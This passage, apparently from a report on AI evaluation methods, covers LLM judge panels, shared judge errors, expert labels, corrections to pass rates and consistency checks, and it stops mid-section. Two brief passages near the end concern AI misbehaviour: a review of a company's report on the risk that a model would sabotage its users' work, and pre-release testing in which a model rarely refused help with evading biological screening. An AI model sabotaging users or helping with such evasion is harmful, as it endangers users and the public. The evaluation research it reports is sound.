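Even when judges' errors are correlated, there is still a case for using a panel instead of one judge. Kohli compared the panel with the best of its nine members, but a researcher can identify that judge only by checking the verdicts against correct labels. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and the average judge 67.5 percent, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a judge picked at random would be on average.

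The best judge changes with the task, as it did in the 2024 jury experiments. Qwen3 32B was the most accurate on Kohli's main dataset, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 led on a second, with 84.2 percent against the panel's 77.7. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the strongest judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the weakest at judging whether it was complete. A researcher with enough labels to compare the judges may still do better with a single judge than with a panel. On seven datasets with graded scales, Rao and Callison-Burch found no jury whose median score was clearly more accurate than its best member's.

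Some panels are more accurate than any of their members. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) describe a panel used at Amazon to check whether product descriptions supported particular claims, such as a colour or weight. It had 21 judges, made from seven models with three prompts each. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges, but its majority vote was still more accurate than any single judge. Three models from different families with one prompt each were right 91.8 percent of the time, compared with 89.9 percent for one model with three prompts.

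Scarinci and colleagues report that the whole panel was 95.0 percent accurate across 12,726 products, but their scoring was generous. An algorithm had already labeled every product, and the researchers counted its label as correct whenever the panel agreed with it, which happened 89 percent of the time. Experts decided the other 1,416 cases, and the panel was right on 786 of them, or 56 percent. Those cases were probably harder than average, since the panel and the algorithm had disagreed.

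An expert also reviewed 400 of the labels on which the panel and the algorithm agreed, and overturned 12, none of them among the 100 on which all 21 judges had been unanimous. Unanimity was much more trustworthy here than in Kohli's experiment. The task was probably clearer, since a description often either states a product's colour or doesn't. The algorithm had also agreed with the judges on those 100 labels, so the result does not show how reliable their unanimity is by itself.

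Choosing judges whose errors differ may make a panel slightly more accurate. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate of their 32 judges and tried replacing one or two of them. In all eight tests, they found a replacement that raised accuracy, by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and also made the judges' errors more varied. The judges they removed had ranked among the six most accurate, while the new ones ranked between 15th and 32nd. A weaker judge can therefore help a panel more than a stronger one if its errors differ more from those of the other judges. But the researchers chose and tested each panel on the same items, so some of the improvement may not carry over to new items.

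### Differences among human reviewers

*Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (Goyal, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2024) examines how differences between reviewers affect their reviews, using data from ICML 2020, a machine learning conference with 4,991 submissions. Most papers had at least three reviewers, so the researchers could compare two pairs of reviewers on the same paper, such as one pair from the same organisation and one from different organisations. They measured how much the reviews in each pair repeated each other, and how much of the paper and the reviewing criteria the pair covered.

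Reviews repeated each other less when the reviewers came from different organisations, worked on different topics, differed in seniority or belonged to separate co-author networks. Geographic diversity had no detectable effect. Most of the effects were small. On a scale from 0 to 1, separate co-author networks reduced the overlap in wording by about 0.03. Different research topics had a larger effect, increasing coverage of the points in a paper's abstract by about 0.1.

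Of the differences between reviewers, only separate co-author networks also reduced repetition when two reviewers discussed the same criterion. People who publish together, or with the same colleagues, have probably learned similar standards, which their nationalities would not reveal. Knowing which company developed an AI judge may be similarly unhelpful for predicting what the judge learned, since the three most similar pairs in Kohli's panel each combined judges from different companies.

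Goyal and colleagues compared what reviewers wrote but did not measure whether the reviewers were right. One reviewer could discuss a paper's proofs and another its experiments, and both could overlook the same false assumption.

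## Where an independent standard can come from

Researchers need an independent standard to expose an error that every evaluator shares. Such a standard consists of labels or outcomes that don't derive from the judge, the candidate or their shared training. Few sets of labels fully meet that definition, but three questions help show how close a set comes.

The independence of a set of labels depends partly on who made them, since another language model may make the same mistakes as the judge. It also depends on what the labellers could see. A person who knows that the judge passed an answer may look for reasons to agree, and a person who knows which company's model wrote it may let their opinion of the company affect the grade. It also matters whether a related model drafted labels for people to check, wrote reference answers or chose which items to include.

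*A Judge Should Know What Changed* does well on all three. Human annotators decided whether each edit to a text changed the correct verdict, and separate model families made the edits, verified them and judged them. But human labels can also have problems. The same paper reports that a program using only surface features, such as length, predicted 67.4 percent of the human votes in MT-Bench. Longer answers may often be better, but a judge that shares people's taste in length can match their votes without assessing the content. The makers of RewardBench tried to prevent this by keeping the better answer no longer than the worse one. As a result, the shorter answer is correct in 59.7 percent of pairs, which rewards a judge for preferring short answers.

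### Incorporation bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. They measure a new test's accuracy by comparing its results with a reference standard, the best available diagnosis. If the test result is part of the evidence for that diagnosis, the test looks more accurate than it is. David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein described this as incorporation bias in 1978. QUADAS, a 2003 checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, gives the example of a study of MRI scans for multiple sclerosis in which the reference diagnosis relies partly on MRI. Another item on the checklist is whether the people making the reference diagnosis knew the test result, which can bias them even if they are not supposed to use it.

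The same thing happens when researchers use models so that they need fewer human labels. Suppose a judge and a second model each mark the same 100 answers as pass or fail. The researcher accepts their verdict as correct when they agree, and has an expert decide when they differ. Assume the expert is always right.

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge right** | 72 | 8 |
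| **Judge wrong** | 8 | 12 |

The judge is right on 80 answers. But the researcher also counts the 12 that both models got wrong, so the judge appears to be right on 92. With two possible labels,

**measured accuracy = true accuracy + share of items that both models get wrong**

If the models' errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 4 answers and the judge would appear to be right on 84. The expert made no mistakes and need not have seen either verdict, but never saw the answers that both models got wrong. The remedy is for the expert to also label a sample of the answers on which the models agree, as Scarinci and colleagues did at Amazon.

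RewardBench 2 (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a test for models that score answers, bases some of its correctness labels on agreement between language models. When those models agree on a wrong label, a judge scores higher for repeating the mistake than for avoiding it.

### Outcomes and executable checks

A program that runs code or counts commas does not depend on any model's opinion, so it avoids incorporation bias. But it can only measure what can be checked mechanically. Afrasyab (2026), in *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, gave four models 100 multiple-choice questions from a US medical licensing exam, and a program marked the answers by comparing letters. The models answered 92 to 96 percent correctly. In open conversation, the same models sometimes answered patients confidently when essential information was missing, which comparing letters could not detect.

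Real outcomes can serve as a standard for judgments that no program can check. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals based on literature up to 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals covered similar tasks and methods but rarely matched the concrete approaches that researchers pursued.

Researchers may have overlooked work worth doing, so a standard based on their papers would count a brilliant proposal that nobody else thought of as a miss. *IdeaTaste* addresses this with a blinded expert review, in which the proposals that matched no human paper did worst. This suggests that those proposals were weak rather than overlooked, though experts from the same communities may share the researchers' blind spots.

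*TastyBench* uses another outcome, how quickly a paper collects citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed measure of research quality. The 2014 NeurIPS reviewers' scores did not predict citations among accepted papers, which could mean that the scores, the citations or both are poor measures of quality. Outcomes also take time to observe, and a developer who has to choose between two models this week cannot wait a year to see which model's advice worked.

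### Reference answers and other bodies' rules

A judge with a reference answer can compare responses against it instead of deciding for itself what is true. But the reference answer can be wrong, and then every evaluator that uses it makes the same error. One of Afrasyab's tests deleted the patient description from each exam question and added the option "not enough information", which it counted as the only correct choice. The models picked another option 10 to 20 percent of the time on the US exam and 86 to 92 percent of the time on a second exam. The second exam's questions were short, and many could be answered without the deleted text, so the answer key was at fault.

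Reference answers work less well when a question has many good answers. A judge that compares an essay with a single reference essay may penalise a better essay for being different.

A developer can also adopt a standard that another body wrote, such as a medical licensing exam. That body has no stake in which company's model does best. But it wrote the questions to test doctors, so the exam may leave out things that matter more for chatbots, like how to respond to an incomplete message. HealthBench was designed for chatbots, but OpenAI created it, so it is more independent as a test of Claude than as a test of GPT.

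Judges can interpret the same rules differently, as Zhang, Sleight and colleagues found. Even if a regulator wrote the rules, a judge supplied by the candidate's own developer could still interpret them in a way that favours the candidate.

### Two clinicians and four judges

Blinded experts are the usual independent standard for open-ended work. In the main part of the July 2026 medical study, Afrasyab took 50 conversations from HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A good reply would acknowledge the gap, ask a question or express suitable uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each replied to all 50 conversations and then judged all 200 replies.

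When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, it rated 14 percent of its own replies overconfident, which put it in second place. The other three judges put the figure at 30 percent. Judges still favoured their own replies on average after adjustment for each judge's general strictness (p = 0.04), although the result for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. Each company had only one model in the study, so favouritism toward a company's models would look the same as favouritism toward a judge's own style.

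Two clinicians with no ties to the four companies then assessed 50 of the replies without seeing which model wrote them or what the judges had decided. They agreed on 37, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. Their agreement and approval rates imply that both approved 24 replies and both rejected 13. The more lenient clinician approved 11 that the stricter one rejected, and the reverse was true of 2. Most of their disagreement was therefore about how much uncertainty a reply should express.

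The last column of the table is calculated from the published counts of each judge's disagreements with each clinician, which narrow each value to a small range.

| Evaluator | Replies approved, out of 50 | Approved among the 13 that both clinicians rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter clinician | 26 | 0 |
| More lenient clinician | 35 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 33 | 3 to 5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36 | 6 to 8 |
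| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 6 to 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 42 | 7 or 8 |

All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other one. The judges' leniency doesn't seem to depend only on which clinician they are compared with, since three of them approved about half of the replies that neither clinician accepted (last column). The judges were rarely too strict, failing at most 2 of the 24 replies that both clinicians approved.

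All four judges approved 31 of the 50 replies, but the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of those, so the judges' agreement was not a reliable guide. Requiring approval from all four judges matched the stricter clinician's decisions better than requiring approval from any two (kappa = 0.56 against 0.30), but Grok alone did about as well (0.55). These differences are uncertain because there were only 50 replies.

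Afrasyab, a physician, also rated the replies and agreed with the stricter clinician on 47. A majority vote of the three would mostly have reproduced the views of the person who designed the study, so Afrasyab treated it as a secondary standard. Some of the test items were also poor, because 14 of the 33 different shortened messages they came from could still be answered and 7 asked for help with rewriting or administrative tasks. Afrasyab also selected the clinical items where information was really missing. On those, the gap between the judges and the majority vote was 29 percentage points, compared with 21 overall.

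### Experts on research proposals

Clinicians at least have a common training. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. No answer key exists for which proposal is better, and a proposal's outcome may take years to emerge.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated the proposals for each question, then discussed them in pairs and revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 percent of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement was 68 percent among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence.

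The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The correct label for each pair is the preference of one researcher who was strongly confident and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate human accuracy, Baig and colleagues sampled scores from the researchers who had not taken part in the labeling researcher's discussion. These scores matched the label 77 percent of the time. The more usual calculation gave 83 percent on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals.

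The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the labels 60 percent of the time. Nearly all the others scored within the range chance could explain. In November, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reported a rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Models with stronger general ability have not yet come closer to these researchers' preferences.

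Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues told both researchers and models not to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did so anyway. When the team removed the question, the models' accuracy on these 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points.

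People supplied the labels, but Claude wrote the proposals and repeatedly selected the best ones before any researcher saw them. If two proposals were selected because Claude rated them highly, another Claude model may have little basis for choosing between them, even if its preferences are much like the researchers'. This could have lowered Fable 5's score, though the experiment did not test whether it did.

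The 77 percent also applies only to clear cases, since it measures how often researchers agree when one of them is very confident and sees a large difference. For ordinary pairs of proposals, this group of experts did not provide a standard for evaluating a model.

### What a standard means when experts differ

Some disagreements between experts come from mistakes that discussion can fix. When Baig and colleagues sorted the reasons that came up in the researchers' discussions, they found that one person had misread the proposal in 17 percent of cases and didn't know about earlier work in 9 percent. But 23 percent came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work on other models, and 21 percent from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. Experiments could eventually settle the disagreements about facts, but they couldn't settle how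 much novelty should count.

Luke Guerdan and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, argue that the usual way of collecting labels hides this problem. Evaluators have to choose one rating, even when they think more than one is reasonable. People and AI judges may then resolve the same doubt differently, and the researcher counts the difference as the judge's error.

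Suppose that 70 of 100 replies are clearly good or clearly bad, and either verdict is defensible for the other 30. The human raters judge the 70 clear replies correctly. The form makes them choose a verdict for the other 30 too, and they fail them all. Judge 1 is right on all 70 clear replies but passes the other 30. Judge 2 fails the 30, like the human raters, but gets 10 of the clear replies wrong. Judge 1 therefore agrees with the human labels 70 percent of the time and Judge 2 agrees 90 percent of the time. A researcher would choose Judge 2 on that basis, even though it gave 10 indefensible verdicts and Judge 1 gave none.

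Guerdan and colleagues propose asking raters to mark every rating they consider reasonable, then checking whether the judge's verdicts fall within that set. Across 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, the usual method sometimes selected a judge that performed up to 31 percent worse than the one their method selected.

On this view, an independent standard can rule out some verdicts and allow several others, without giving one right answer for every item. The 13 replies that both clinicians rejected are an approximate example, since the judges that approved them had neither clinician's support. The example is only approximate because two people who disagree may each think the other is plainly wrong, so a researcher would have to ask each of them which verdicts they could accept.

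If the raters accept both verdicts for most items, the standard is too permissive and nearly any judge will pass. And if a hospital has to decide whether to use a chatbot, someone must still choose between the stricter doctor's threshold and the more lenient one's, because collecting more data on the doctors' ratings won't determine which threshold to use.

### Correcting a pass rate

Once there are labels to trust, a researcher can use a few of them to correct a judge's verdicts on many answers. Two quantities describe the judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it fails. The observed pass rate combines good answers that the judge passed correctly with bad ones that it passed by mistake:

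observed = sensitivity × true + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true)

Solving for the true pass rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

**true pass rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of a candidate's answers and has a sensitivity of 0.95. If the judge's specificity is 0.70, the true pass rate is 0.50 / 0.65 = 76.9 percent. If its specificity is 0.50, the true pass rate is 0.30 / 0.45 = 66.7 percent.

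These could be two candidates with the same judge. A judge will often have a lower specificity for a candidate that shares its mistakes. A researcher who measured specificity over both candidates together might get 0.60. The formula would then give both candidates 72.7 percent, hiding the 10-point gap between them. Each pair of judge and candidate therefore needs its own calibration, as Kim and colleagues recommend.

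Separate calibration requires many labels. If people label 50 answers from a candidate that is right about 77 percent of the time, only about 12 will be wrong. The estimate of specificity depends entirely on those 12, so its standard error would be about 0.13. Moving the estimate by one standard error in either direction would change the corrected pass rate from 76.9 percent to 71 or 81 percent.

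The formula also magnifies errors when the judge is inaccurate. Measured against the stricter clinician, GPT-5.5 had a sensitivity of 0.96 (25 of 26 good replies) but a specificity of only 0.29 (7 of 24 bad ones). The formula's denominator is then about 0.25, so a one-point error in the observed pass rate becomes a four-point error in the corrected rate.

Correction also doesn't show which standard is right, because it removes the judge's departures from the labels but keeps any errors in the labels. For the 50 medical replies, correcting GPT-5.5's approval rate of 84 percent would give 52 percent with the stricter clinician's labels and 70 percent with the more lenient clinician's.

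### Validating a comparison

Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, an October paper, gives a formula for how much a judge's errors distort the difference between two conditions. For each condition, let p be the true rate of whatever the judge is looking for, α the rate at which the judge reports it when it is absent, and β the rate at which the judge misses it. The judge's net error in that condition is

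**b = α(1 − p) − βp**

and the measured difference between two conditions is wrong by the difference between their values of b. The distortion disappears only if the net errors are equal.

A judge with the same error rates for two candidates can still understate the gap between them. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.95 and its specificity is 0.70 for both. If one candidate is right 90 percent of the time and the other 60 percent, the judge will pass 88.5 percent of the first candidate's answers and 69 percent of the second's. The true gap of 30 points shrinks to 19.5. The order is still right, because equal error rates shrink every gap by the same factor, here 0.65. If the error rates differ between candidates, the order can change too.

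Crayton tested this with six models and 180 questions about cities, films and scientists that do not exist. After a model answered, a follow-up message might neutrally ask it to reconsider, express confidence in the model's knowledge, or insist that the thing was real. An automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim, using fixed rules and, for unclear cases, an LLM judge.

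In a balanced sample of 288 replies, the scorer did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. F1 is high when a scorer finds most of the real cases and raises few false alarms. But the false-alarm rate ranged from 2.6 percent under one kind of prompt to 33.3 percent under another. These rates came from small groups, and the differences between them were not statistically significant (p = 0.11).

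Crayton therefore checked the comparisons directly by relabelling replies from the same models to the same questions under different follow-ups, with 300 cases for each comparison.

| Comparison | Scorer's difference | Reference difference |
|---|---|---|
| Expressing confidence in the model, against neutral | +9.3 points | +2.3 points |
| Confidence and insisting the thing exists, against neutral | +11.3 points | +7.0 points |
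| Confidence and insistence, against telling the model to assume it exists | −16.3 points | −16.7 points |

The scorer's result for the first comparison would have looked like a real effect of encouragement, but with the reference labels, the difference could easily have been zero. The other two comparisons kept their direction, and the last hardly changed. The scorer's reliability depended on the comparison, so a single accuracy figure could not have shown whether to trust it.

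Crayton also tried the Rogan and Gladen formula on the second comparison, with sensitivity and specificity measured separately for each prompt on 48 replies. The scorer found unsupported claims in 39.7 percent of replies to the neutral prompt and 51.0 percent of replies to the insistent one. The corrected rates were 37.2 and 40.3 percent, a difference of 3.2 points before rounding. But the 95 percent interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points, too wide to be useful. Detecting a 10-point difference in false-alarm rates would take, for each prompt, roughly 292 replies that contain no unsupported claims.

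The results also depend on the sample. Under the neutral prompt, 95.8 percent of the claims the scorer flagged in the balanced sample were real, compared with 66.7 percent in a sample that Crayton filled with difficult cases. Hard cases are useful for finding a judge's weaknesses but not for estimating how often it errs in ordinary use.

The study's main weakness is that its reference labels came from another language model, Mistral Large 3. Labels from a second model, MiniMax M3, differed on only 4.75 percent of the replies, but the two models could share errors. Crayton says that neither provides ground truth. The results show that the scorer and the reference treat the prompts differently, but people would have to label some of the replies to determine which is right.

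### How many labels a judge can save

Prediction-powered inference, the method behind Arawjo's corrected tests, avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. For a pass rate, it works as follows:

**estimate = judge's pass rate on all answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate on the labelled answers)**

Suppose a judge passes 80 percent of 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and pass 71 percent, while the judge passes 82 percent of the same 200. The judge is 11 points too lenient on this sample, so the estimated share of all 10,000 answers that people would pass is 80 − 11 = 69 percent.

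Combining the judge's verdicts with the human labels reduces the margin of error. The 200 human labels alone would give a margin of about 6.3 points. If the judge and the human labellers disagree on 15 percent of the answers, the combined estimate has a margin of about 5.2 points, because the difference between the judge's verdict and the human label varies less from answer to answer than the human labels do. Even a badly biased judge can help if its verdicts correlate with the human labels. The labelled answers must be a random sample of the answers under study, and each candidate needs its own sample.

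Newer versions of the method give the judge less weight when its verdicts predict the human labels poorly. With the best weight and an unlimited supply of judged answers, n human labels give the same precision as n / (1 − r²) human labels would without the judge, where r is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. Arawjo recommends using a judge only if r² is at least about 0.4, and considers a judge with r² below 0.2 too poor to use.

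This formula also limits how many labels a judge can save when it evaluates the strongest models. Florian Dorner, Vivian Nastl and Moritz Hardt proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (2025) that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

The reason is easiest to see with right-or-wrong answers. Suppose the candidate is right with probability p, and the judge's verdicts are right more than half the time but no more often than the candidate is. The most informative judge of this kind never passes a wrong answer, and its only mistakes are failing right ones. Its r² is 1 − 1/(2p), so each label used with the judge is worth at most 2p labels used without it. Since p can't exceed 1, a judge can at most double the value of the labels.

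For a candidate that is right 80 percent of the time, a judge that is no more accurate than the candidate can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of at most 1.6. Estimating the candidate's accuracy to within 5 points takes about 246 human labels without a judge and at least 154 with such a judge. Real judges will usually save fewer labels, because they also pass some wrong answers.

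A judge can save more if it is more accurate than the candidate, which can happen when checking an answer is easier than producing one, or when a developer uses its best model to test a smaller one. The limit applies when a developer evaluates its newest model and has nothing better to judge it with. Experts are also hardest to find in that case, because fewer people can tell whether the answers are right.

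### Outside evaluators

AI companies have recently begun to let other organisations evaluate them from the inside. In October 2026, Anthropic gave staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six evaluators have this access and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence among its requirements for evaluators, and states that they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate.

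In November, OpenAI announced similar agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. METR now evaluates both companies, which makes its findings easier to compare, but a mistake in its methods could affect its assessments of both.

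A separate organisation may still use the developer's standard. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users' work. METR saw the unredacted report and gave its own opinion, but it was reviewing an argument that Anthropic had written. An evaluator in that position can find faults in the argument, but has to do extra work to find risks the argument leaves out.

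SecureBio, which studies biological risks, ran its own tests on an OpenAI model before its release in November. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with some external safeguards switched off rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening. After SecureBio told OpenAI, the company supplied a version that refused every such request in the test. OpenAI had apparently missed the problem in its own checks or left it unfixed. The second result is weaker evidence than the first, because OpenAI by then knew what SecureBio was testing for. New questions would better show how general the fix is.

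Readers may also be unable to check an outside evaluator's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but it writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have read it differently.

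SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic can't withdraw. Gyges cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that METR works from Constellation, a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Baig and colleagues recruited some of their researchers from the same centre. People who work together and discuss the same questions can come to share a standard, much as essay markers do in training, though social ties don't show that METR's findings are wrong.

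Funding may also link an evaluator to the company whose system it evaluates. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to fund them.

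An outside organisation that has to grade thousands of transcripts will probably use LLM judges too. If it uses Claude to grade Claude, the judge shares training with the system it grades, even though the organisation is separate. Evaluators could let readers assess how independent the grading was by naming the judge models and publishing how often the models' verdicts matched those of people who saw neither these verdicts nor the name of the system.

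## What consistency checks can and cannot reveal

Expert labels are expensive and real outcomes take time, so researchers also look for errors without knowing the right answers. A consistency check compares an evaluator's verdicts with each other. For example, if a judge prefers answer A to answer B, but prefers B when the two answers are shown in the opposite order, at least one of those verdicts is wrong.

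Consistent verdicts are weak evidence that a judge is accurate. A judge that always picks the longer answer would be consistent every time, however bad the longer answers were.

### What a contradiction proves

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) describes a way to find errors in systems that outperform people, where no person can supply the right answers. The method tests whether a model's answers follow rules about how correct answers must relate to each other. For example, if a model gives Argentina a 50 percent chance of winning the World Cup, it must give the team at least a 50 percent chance of getting through the group stage. If it says 40 percent, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong, but the test doesn't show which.

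Leela Chess Zero, a chess program that plays better than any human, sometimes evaluates equivalent positions differently. Rotating a board without pawns or castling doesn't change who should win, so the program's evaluation should stay the same. In a test of 200,000 positions, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), its evaluations of equivalent boards differed by more than 0.1 in 6.1 percent of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09 percent. Letting the program search eight times as far reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the check. An inconsistency proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, but an evaluator with some inconsistencies can still be very good overall.

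Contradictions also give a minimum error rate. Each time a judge changes its verdict after an order swap, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, so

**average error rate over both orders ≥ share of changed verdicts / 2**

In the study by Norman and colleagues, the median judge changed its verdict on 9 percent of pairs from MT-Bench and 17 percent of pairs from JudgeBench. It must therefore have been wrong at least 4.5 percent of the time on MT-Bench and 8.5 percent of the time on JudgeBench.

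A judge's true error rate can be much higher than the minimum implied by an order swap. Llama 3.3 70B changed its verdict on 25.3 percent of JudgeBench pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, which implies an error rate of at least 12.7 percent. Measured against the correct labels, its error rate was about 34 percent. Most of its errors were probably on pairs where it gave the same wrong verdict in both orders, which an order swap can't detect.

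### Changing the order, the wording or the format

An order swap is only informative if the researcher compares the verdicts pair by pair. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) swapped the order of the answers for three judges in *LFQA-HP-1M*, a collection of human preferences between long answers, and found that the judges' accuracy changed by at most 2 percentage points. That doesn't show that the judges were stable, because if a swap turns ten right verdicts into wrong ones and ten wrong verdicts into right ones, accuracy stays the same even though 20 verdicts have changed.

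Paraphrase checks change the wording but keep the meaning. When Jahan and colleagues used a program to replace important words with synonyms, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 2.6 percent of its original value. When they introduced small spelling changes, it fell by 10.7 percent. The larger drop is harder to interpret, because they measured accuracy against human labels for the clean versions, and a judge could reasonably prefer an answer without misspelled words.

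A researcher can also ask the same judge both to score answers and to compare them directly. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts a judge as inconsistent if it gives one answer a higher score but does not prefer it in a direct comparison, or if it gives two answers the same score but prefers one of them. The second case need not involve an error. If the answers deserve 4.1 and 4.4 on a scale that allows only whole numbers, a careful judge will give both a 4 and still prefer the better one.

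The same problem arises with ties. A judge may call A and B equal, and B and C equal, but prefer A to C. *TrustJudge* treats this as a contradiction, but the differences between A and B and between B and C may each have been too small to notice, while the difference between A and C was not. A contradiction proves that a judge is wrong only if correct verdicts in the same format could never produce it.

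### Cycles among three answers

Transitivity is the rule that if answer A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A breaks this rule, and its verdicts form a cycle. If the three answers have a true order, at least one of those verdicts is wrong. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible combinations of verdicts are cycles.

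In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar (2026) had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 news articles, which gives 56 possible triples of summaries per article. On coherence, only 0.8 to 4.1 percent of triples formed cycles (A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A), depending on the judge, but between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle. The share of articles is much higher because a single cycle among 56 triples is enough to count an article. On one article, Mistral Small's preferences formed cycles in 30.4 percent of triples, more than the 25 percent expected if coin flips decided each comparison.

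Cycles affected the most articles when the judges compared summaries on fluency or factual consistency. Nearly all the summaries were fluent, so the judges had to choose between ones of almost equal quality. A judge that makes small errors will produce cycles in such cases even if it reliably recognises larger differences.

The results from Jahan and colleagues show how little the rate of cycles can reveal about accuracy.

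| Judge | Triples that formed cycles | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | 68.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | 68.3% |

Gemini formed cycles more than three times as often as GPT-4o but was only about one percentage point less accurate.

Removing the cycles doesn't reliably improve a ranking either. Gupta and Kumar used a method that removes all cycles by reversing as few verdicts as possible, then compared the resulting order of the eight summarisation systems with the human order. The rank correlation rose from 0.571 to 0.643 for Llama 3.1 70B, fell from 0.714 to 0.643 for GPT-4o-mini, and stayed the same for the other two judges. One of these was Mistral Small, whose correlation was 0.071 before and after. Its cycle-free ranking put 15 of the 28 pairs of systems in the same order as people did, which is about the number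 expected by chance.

Some researchers would still rather rate judges by consistency than by human labels. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) argues that human labels introduce human biases, and reports that people's judgments were substantially inconsistent. Its test, SAGE, uses 650 questions to measure whether a judge's preferences are stable for each pair of answers and transitive across a set of them. The paper finds that panels and deeper reasoning can make judges more consistent. It also suggests that explicit criteria help because a judge's preferences otherwise depend on which pair is being compared.

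That makes SAGE useful for finding judges that apply their criteria inconsistently. But a judge that always picks the longer answer would get an excellent score, because ranking by length always produces a consistent order. Human labels may be biased too, but without them a researcher can't tell this judge from a good one.

### Forecasts that fit together

Researchers can apply stricter rules to evaluators that give probabilities. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) extended the 2023 work to ten rules.

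| Check | What the probabilities must satisfy |
|---|---|
| Negation | P(event) + P(no event) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | Two descriptions of the same event get the same probability |
| Consequence | If A implies B, then P(A) ≤ P(B) |
| Conditional probability | P(A) × P(B, given A) = P(A and B) |

They measure a violation by how much someone could be certain to win by betting against the forecaster. For an event with forecast p and its opposite with forecast q, the guaranteed profit is

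**−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))**

Forecasts of 50 and 60 percent add up to 110 percent and give a profit of about 0.01. Forecasts of 89 and 1 percent also miss 100 percent by 10 points, but they give a profit of 0.057. This is a larger violation by that measure because the difference between 1 and 11 percent matters more than the difference between 50 and 60.

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, with various prompts, on questions about events after the models' training data ended. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. For some checks, including conditional probability, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9, while other checks were hardly informative. This is the best evidence that a consistency check can help identify good evaluators before anyone knows the right answers.

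But making a forecaster more consistent did not make it more accurate. The researchers built a version that also forecast the answers to related questions and adjusted its probabilities to remove contradictions. It improved on the checks they had designed it to pass, but not on others. Consistency and accuracy probably go together across models because more capable models have more of both, not because one causes the other. If a model gives an event a 50 percent chance of happening and a 60 percent chance of not happening, changing these to 45 and 55 removes the contradiction, but makes the forecast less accurate if the event happens.

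### Verdicts that ought to change

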